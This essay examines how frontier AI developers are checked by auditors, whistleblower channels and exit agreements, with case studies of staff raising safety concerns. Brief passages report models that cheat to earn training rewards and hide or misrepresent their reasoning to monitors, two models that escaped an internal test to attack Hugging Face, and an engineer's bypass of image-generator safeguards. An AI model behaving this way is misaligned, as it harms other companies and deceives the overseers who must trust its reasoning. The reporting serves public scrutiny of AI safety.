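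The government may not be able to find enough capable evaluators. Commenting on an earlier proposal for testing before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But it also noted that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. The small number of developers also weakens Braithwaite's objection about the cost of inspectors, since five companies need far fewer inspectors than thousands of mines, though the companies would also want to hire anyone qualified for the job.

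Another weakness is that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once. At a rate of one major release every 110 days, about five more would come out in that time.

Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators in his November essay. But in October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. The essay came later and may reflect a change of mind, but Anthropic's support for a specific bill with embedded evaluators would be better evidence of that.

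The main options differ most in whom the checker answers to:

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Duty to tell the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially the widest | Employees, with outside specialists if needed | Answers to the board, but managers may capture it | None |
| Annual auditor (FRONTIER Act, July text) | Records, staff and systems, under the company's security rules | Must have worked with specialists in frontier AI safety | Company hires and pays, but pay cannot depend on the findings | Company must send officials the report |
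| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act, July text) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce Department reviews staff qualifications | Company hires; government licenses | Reports every six months or more often; refers imminent danger within 72 hours |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Left to the company | Left to the company | Company hires, with no legal conditions | None |
| Government evaluator (SAFE AI Act draft) | Works inside the company and tests before internal use and release | Depends on government recruitment | Works for the state | Already part of the state |

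### Who pays the auditor

Every checker in the table except the government evaluators takes money from the company it checks. An auditor who expects to lose next year's contract over a critical report has a reason to soften the report. This incentive may be especially strong in AI, because a verifier with only about five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market by offending one.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, neither a company nor its annual auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the company could not make payment depend on the audit's result. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and would have to disclose where their money came from. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on whether the verifiers were still independent.

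These rules would stop a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from choosing a more lenient firm next time. The bill's rule on licences is a stronger protection. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has assessed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. Like Braithwaite's criminal penalty, this puts whoever is supposed to report a problem at risk if they stay silent. Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI policy group Fathom, defends the bill on similar grounds in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, calling for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

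Because catastrophes are rare, a lax verifier could keep its clients and licence for years before real-world outcomes exposed it. To catch one sooner, the Commerce Department would have to repeat some of the verifier's work. The bill lets the department order extra assessments to check earlier findings, but it would need its own experts to know when to order them and whether to trust the results. A regulator that relied on private verifiers because it lacked expertise would struggle to supervise them.

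Boeing's history suggests that government employment does not guarantee independence either. FAA managers were government employees, yet they overruled their own specialists at the company's request. Evaluators who spend years inside one developer could likewise come to see its deadlines as their own, and some might hope to work there later. Moving them between companies would reduce the first risk, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that justified placing them inside.

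Congress could also amend the bill to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient verifier. It could require a company to explain why it has replaced a verifier, which the bill's section on verifiers does not do. Braithwaite suggested such a notice for compliance directors in 1982. Congress could go further and have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a charge on developers. The bill already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

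## Internal reporting channels and agreements that restrict speech

Employees may notice a fault at any time, while auditors and evaluators examine a company only at intervals. Most employees who report a fault first do so inside the company. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported internally, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that supports staff at frontier developers and campaigns for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The agreements employees have signed may affect whether they report at all, and the outcome of an internal report depends on who handles it.

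### A concern's path through the company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) was the most detailed internal reporting policy that any frontier developer had published by January 2026. It divides reports into misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy, and AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that a model or product could harm customers or society, for example because its safeguards are too weak.

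Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that the company is testing a new model without proper monitoring, and that the head of research approved this to meet a release date. OpenAI would want the engineer to raise the problem in ordinary meetings first. If that fails, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. Internal reporting can still fail if staff distrust the people who receive reports. One specialist interviewed for the Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) said that some organisations staff their channels with someone known to retaliate.

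OpenAI says that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and that Compliance can exchange messages with the reporter without learning who it is. But if only five people knew about the monitoring, the head of research has five suspects. If the engineer has already objected in a meeting, as the policy recommends, there is just one. A vaguer report would protect the engineer better, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate reports that are too vague. An investigator could reduce the risk by requesting the same records from several teams, so that the request does not single out one team.

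Compliance then sorts the report, which determines how the company handles it. Compliance checks misconduct reports for conflicts of interest, then passes them to an investigation team. Safety concerns get a review with subject experts, which OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". The review covers whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was safe. Compliance could close a case if the head of research had the authority to make the decision and knew the facts.

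This test suits honest disagreements between experts, which are common in AI research, but it is a weak check on an executive who knowingly accepts a danger. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring in 2026 had already reached top executives, who had made their decision. The engineer would do better to identify a broken rule, since OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct.

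In a misconduct case, the investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether a violation occurred. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Someone more senior can fill this role if the accused is a junior manager, but the policy does not make clear who fills it if the accused runs a division or the whole company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders.

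Anthropic's channel has a similar weakness. In December 2025, reports went to the responsible scaling officer, who also helped decide on training and release. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to the company's president. But an employee who reported that Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards would be questioning a decision the officer had approved, even if the report didn't mention the officer.

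OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to notify the reporter once the review has finished. In retaliation and harassment cases, Compliance may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case. This check could reveal a sudden demotion, but it would probably come too early to reveal a poor pay rise at the next annual review. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager could describe a reprisal as either.

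OpenAI's policy has no equivalent of the Exxon rule, under which employees who got no answer were to go directly to the board's audit committee. Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI found no right of appeal. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that staff could report to a board member or committee, but the policy OpenAI published in January lists neither as a contact.

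Finally, someone has to keep a record of reports and look for patterns in it. Ten Boeing employees went public with safety concerns after the death of another whistleblower, Joshua Dean. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that none of the Boeing whistleblowers could describe the whole problem because they had not known about one another. A good central record would have connected their reports. Records also help a reporter who later has to prove retaliation. However, a company may try to withhold them as confidential communications with its lawyers, and AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not rule this out.

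AIWI cites research that internal reporters account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and it urges staff with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer first. The advice is sensible, but the statistic is weaker evidence that internal reporting is dangerous than it seems. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reporters even if reporting to a regulator were just as risky.

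### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The main improvement was putting Compliance in charge. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was of lawyers, human resources and executives.

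Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other unpublished policies cover other concerns. Anthropic also gives staff an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but it describes its anonymous channel as a way to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, so an employee who saw a breach of that framework alone would have to find out which channel to use.

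In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies. Google has a public code of conduct, and it told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The table combines what was public in January with companies' answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which has no answers from Meta.

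| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, January 2026 | Yes | In part | General code of conduct only | None | None |
| Covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only breaches of law | Unknown |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Unknown |
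| Protects reports outside the company | Yes, to government bodies | Yes | Yes | Only to regulators | Unknown |
| Sets penalties for retaliators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |

Outsiders cannot check most of these answers, and some seem to overstate what the companies allow. All four companies said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. OpenAI's published policy does not mention a power to hire outside experts, and it offers only a review for safety complaints. xAI gave the weakest answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed whistleblowing policies among the major gaps at xAI, Meta and other lower-ranked companies.

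A written policy cannot prove that a channel works. Better evidence would be the number of reports, how many led to a change, and how many reporters later left the company. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, no major AI company publishes such figures, whereas 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their cases. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, but this does not commit it to publishing the results.

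AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies. He declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

### What staff know about their channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and reports that a large share did not know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system, and that some suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said the company automatically told managers when an employee took training on the whistleblowing process. Learning how to use the channel could therefore mark someone as a possible whistleblower.

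AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for these findings, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may also distrust their employer more than most of their colleagues do. AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, on what staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta might want to report and what stops them. AIWI intends to publish a report on the answers.

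Comments AIWI collected earlier suggest that fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements are often unenforceable under US law against people who report wrongdoing to the government, but an employee who does not know this may stay silent anyway.

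### How contracts keep staff quiet

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. A company can ask for either when it hires someone, but it has the most leverage when the person is leaving and wants something from the company, such as severance pay or shares.

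An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This can be quicker and cheaper for both sides, but it keeps evidence out of public view. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. Transformer reported that when she appeared on stage in London months later, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

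AI companies also have leverage over staff through shares. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares or similar rights. While a company is private, its staff cannot sell these on a stock exchange. They often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company buys shares from staff or arranges for investors to do so.

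The company controls which employees may sell their shares and on what terms. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that it could use this control to make staff sign broad confidentiality agreements. It would not need to confiscate any shares, because an employee excluded from a sale would still own them but might be unable to use them to pay a mortgage or a lawyer. A stock market listing would weaken this leverage, because staff could eventually sell without the company's help.

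### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the best-known case, news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

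Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, putting at risk nearly $2 million, which AIWI reports was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI had opened the anonymous Integrity Line for current staff to raise concerns in April 2024, while it was still pressing departing employees to promise silence.

Even if someone in Kokotajlo's position had thought there was only a 5% chance of losing the money, refusing to sign would have carried an expected loss of $100,000 before legal fees, and a small chance of losing most of what the family owned. The employee would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit of a public warning would go to other people.

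Soon after the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. According to AIWI, OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except those that were mutual. Anthropic removed such terms from its standard agreements too, and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. A few weeks after the story broke, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter.

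In July 2024, OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC that covered more than non-disparagement terms. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to government whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from speaking to regulators. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outcome.

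OpenAI's 2026 policy allows staff to report to regulators, law enforcement and Congress without telling the company first. This fills a gap that Wilson and colleagues criticised in 2025, when OpenAI's assurances appeared to leave out Congress. In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it still had confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosures, and mutual non-disparagement agreements in specific cases.

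OpenAI's retreat depended on publicity and did not change the law. As Bullock and Arnold note, the company's promise did not prevent another AI company from proposing similar terms. The promise also came only after at least one person had been willing to risk losing a fortune.

### Rule 21F-17

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating directly with the agency about a possible violation of securities law. The SEC can therefore penalise a company for imposing an agreement that restricts such communication, even if the company never enforces it and nobody stays silent because of it.

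Under SEC Rule 21F-17, a company can be penalized as soon as it presents a contract that impedes employees from reporting to the SEC. Without such a rule, a company has little reason to leave out an unenforceable clause. Adding one costs almost nothing, and the worst likely result is that a judge ignores it. The clause may still deter employees who cannot tell whether it is valid or cannot afford to find out.

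GAO supported this reasoning in March 2026, after interviewing officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that work on whistleblowing or employment practices. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage people from reporting, and can do so even when a court would not enforce the terms. These are the views of a small group with direct experience, so they do not measure how many reports such agreements prevent.

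Between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, the SEC brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting, including a record 11 in the 2024 financial year. The largest penalty was $18 million, a serious sum for many companies but only 0.36% of annual revenue for an AI developer with revenue of $5 billion a year.

The rule's larger limitation is that it protects communication about securities law but not about dangerous models. The employees who complained about OpenAI had to argue that breaking public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this logic, staff at a company that had made no safety commitments would have nothing to report. Of the four agencies GAO examined, only the SEC acts directly against restrictive agreements. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates retaliation,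 acts against an agreement only when an employer uses it to retaliate, although it also refuses to approve settlements that stop workers from reporting to the government.

### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival that learned how a developer trained its best model could save years of research, and a published description of a weak safeguard could help criminals bypass it. OpenAI (2026) bans staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security as one reason. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that these could expose trade secrets.

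The danger of disclosing confidential information depends mostly on who receives it. Wilson and colleagues argue that a whistleblower can often describe a risk without revealing a trade secret, because the finding that a model is dangerous is separate from the method used to build it. When the evidence includes secrets, the whistleblower can give it only to the authorities. A federal trade secrets law already protects some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not disclosures to competitors or the press.

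The engineer in the earlier example could tell a regulator which model the company tested, on which dates monitoring was missing, who approved this, and where the company kept the records. The report would not need to contain the model's code or explain how to defeat its safeguards. A regulator with the legal power to demand those details could obtain them from the company under the regulator's own security rules.

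A well-run government channel can also benefit companies. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommended a designated hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly to assure companies that officials would handle their information securely and that it would be less likely to reach competitors. Employees who can call an official they trust also have less reason to send documents to a journalist.

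Confining disclosures to regulators protects the public only if the regulator understands the report and acts on it. One employee who responded to AIWI's survey said that an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, with limited exceptions under European law. An American employee who had raised a concern internally without success, and then heard nothing from the authorities, would have to choose between staying silent and breaking the policy.

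## What happened when AI company staff raised safety concerns

Since 2024, a few cases of employees raising safety concerns at OpenAI and Microsoft have become public in enough detail to follow from the first warning to the outcome. In most of them, the company and the employee still disagree about something important.

### A security memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign spies stealing its models or the ideas behind them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After what he describes as a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

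By Aschenbrenner's account, the directors then pressed executives about security, and the executives made clear they were very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him several months later, in the spring of 2024, after finding that he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already published a similar timeline. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of just warning him again.

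OpenAI's account is different. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions, but a spokesperson later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims. The two accounts cannot both be right about the memo. OpenAI's record of the dismissal might settle the question, but it is not public.

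Office politics may also have contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was one of very few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in late 2023. Aschenbrenner says that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for going to the board, which Exxon's rule required of employees whose warnings got no answer. The memo may still have done some good, since he says it led directors to question executives. Fortune (2025) reported that two months after his dismissal he published a viral essay on the future of AI, then built a hedge fund around its ideas. A less prominent employee might not recover from a dismissal so easily.

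### A Microsoft engineer's letter to the Federal Trade Commission

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that the tool used. He also found that the tool would produce sexualised images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles.

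Jones reported his concerns inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, but took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to US senators. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and CNBC published his story. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and to change an app store rating that presented it as suitable for everyone.

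Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns in line with its policies. In January, Microsoft and OpenAI had both said that the technique Jones reported did not get past their safety filters, a claim that remains in dispute. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts it described. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but did not comment further. Jones still worked at Microsoft when the story came out.

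Jones had been complaining for three months, so the timing suggests that publicity influenced Microsoft more than his internal reports did. However, Copilot Designer was a public product, so a journalist could check his claims by typing in the same prompts. Most frontier AI staff lack this advantage because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model that way.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

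The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published this letter in June 2024 were not reporting a particular fault. They were worried that staff who found one could not safely tell anyone. Bullock and Arnold quote their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", although many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

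1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away money that staff have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
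4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies. If employees could not go public as a last resort, a company could accept every report and ignore it. But an employee who wrongly decided that the other routes had failed could publish details that help criminals or competitors, and nobody could take them back. The signatories tried to limit this danger by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

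OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Its current policies partly follow the principles. After the dispute over Daniel Kokotajlo's shares, it dropped most of its non-disparagement terms, and it lets staff report to government bodies. But its published policy names no independent organisation that can receive reports, and its restrictions on speaking to the media conflict with the fourth principle.

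Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He still worked there two years later, when he signed another open letter about AI risk. That is mildly encouraging, but the 2024 letter mostly criticised OpenAI's practices rather than his employer's.

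### The dispute over "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer an "adult mode" for sexual and other mature conversations. TechSpot wrote that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed it. She raised her objections inside the company, and The Wall Street Journal reported that she doubted OpenAI could keep the adult content away from teenagers.

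OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

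The order of events is consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's account. An executive can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, and a company should not ignore a discrimination complaint because the accused person has also raised safety concerns. To tell which account is true, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, whether the investigators knew about Beiermeister's objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing.

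Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove in such a case, and that this in itself is a warning to everyone still at the company. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, cautious employees who cannot tell a fair dismissal from a reprisal will assume it was a reprisal. An investigator independent of the executives could help the company as well as its staff, because employees would have a reason to believe the result.

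### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after three and a half years and explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He thought AI companies should instead work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers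 of protection and slow, careful planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he did not blame his former colleagues, whom he described as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI has long argued that gradual release exposes problems while the stakes are low. That argument works only if each failure is small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face attack counts against it because the two models escaped from an internal test, one was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release, and the victim was another company.

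Robinson also thought that the debate should move beyond particular rules and new laws to company culture (Сизов, 2026, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*). This seriously challenges enforced self-regulation, which relies on written rules, and it comes from someone who wrote OpenAI's rules. But the industries he admires did not rely on culture alone. For example, an American nuclear plant can lose its licence if it ignores its resident government inspectors.

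Some online commenters quoted by 爱范儿 questioned Robinson's motives, saying that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many of its shares they own and have sold. Robinson's wealth has no bearing on whether he is right about trial and error, but some people probably can't afford to resign and speak.

### Other departures

Robinson was one of several people who left and then criticised their employer. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) cited his remark when another safety researcher, Steven Adler, left. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

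Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI told NPR (2026) that the agreement ruled out both. This reply did not fully answer her objection, which was mainly to how the company had made the decision.

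Resigning gives a person more freedom to speak, but it ends their access to new evidence. Confidentiality agreements may still bind former employees, so their public statements tend to be general, which gives regulators little to act on. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, he warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

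Public criticism can influence a wider debate. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Sizov credits him with starting a broader discussion, during which Amodei published a plan for more cautious development. Amodei had already signed a statement on the subject in July, so Coxon may have affected the plan's timing more than its content.

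OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information is harder to classify. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites The Wall Street Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) states that OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who received it.

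Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that whether the dismissals were justified depended crucially on the type of information involved. If the three had shared evidence of a danger that the company was ignoring, that would have been in the spirit of the "Right to Warn" letter, which called for staff to be able to approach independent organisations. The letter would not have protected them for sharing the details of a training method for convenience.

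### Do numbers protect individuals?

Hundreds of critics are harder for a company to fire than one, because losing them would disrupt its work and help its competitors. On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development across the whole industry.

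The letter asked Washington for a way to slow AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count that compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. By that rough measure, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

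OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Two months later the companies signed the White House accord, but its four layers of control do not include the tools the letter asked for. thezvi defended the letter's cautious wording as a good compromise between saying more and attracting more signatories, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, objected that the letter played down the danger.

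The letter criticised no company and the employees' own bosses had signed it, which partly explains why so many employees could sign by name. The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether signing in large numbers protects employees who oppose management. In November, Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. This time the staff spoke anonymously, and several said that executives were out of touch with the danger or might put profit ahead of safety.

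Their concerns were more specific than the July letter's. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems could be fixed. Others wanted their companies to keep new models internal or stop training them. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

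"Many" is imprecise, and worried people have more reason than others to call a journalist. The sources may also have asked for anonymity because they were describing secret models rather than because they feared their managers. Still, the contrast with July suggests that staff feel safer signing a letter their chief executive supports than criticising the chief executive.

Events at OpenAI in 2023 show how much power employees have when they agree. Fortune notes that the board reinstated Altman five days after removing him, following pressure from staff and investors. But the staff used their power to help the chief executive against the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Signing a letter of support in large numbers protected the employees who backed Altman, but it made the few who disagreed easier to identify. Aschenbrenner, who had not signed, later faced questions about his loyalty.

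Some employers also punish staff who protest as a group. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency signed a letter of protest to its head in June 2025, and the agency later placed some of them on leave, according to van Deelen (2025). AI researchers are probably safer because they are harder to replace and can find other work quickly, but protection from dismissal does not give them control over decisions. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. The letter aimed to create "shared understanding and solidarity" between workers at competing companies, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI later signed the Pentagon agreement over which Kalinowski resigned. The company said the agreement included limits of the kind the staff wanted, but it is unclear whether their letter influenced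 them.

### The cases compared

The table includes the two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about poor monitoring in 2026. It leaves out the three dismissed researchers because it is unclear whether they were raising a concern.

| Case | Was a breach of law alleged? | Did it reach a regulator? | Did the person leave? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Not publicly | No | Dismissed | Directors questioned executives, he says |
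| Jones, 2024 | Not clearly | Yes, the FTC | Not at the time | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | No | No | Most of the named signatories had already left | OpenAI now follows some of the principles |
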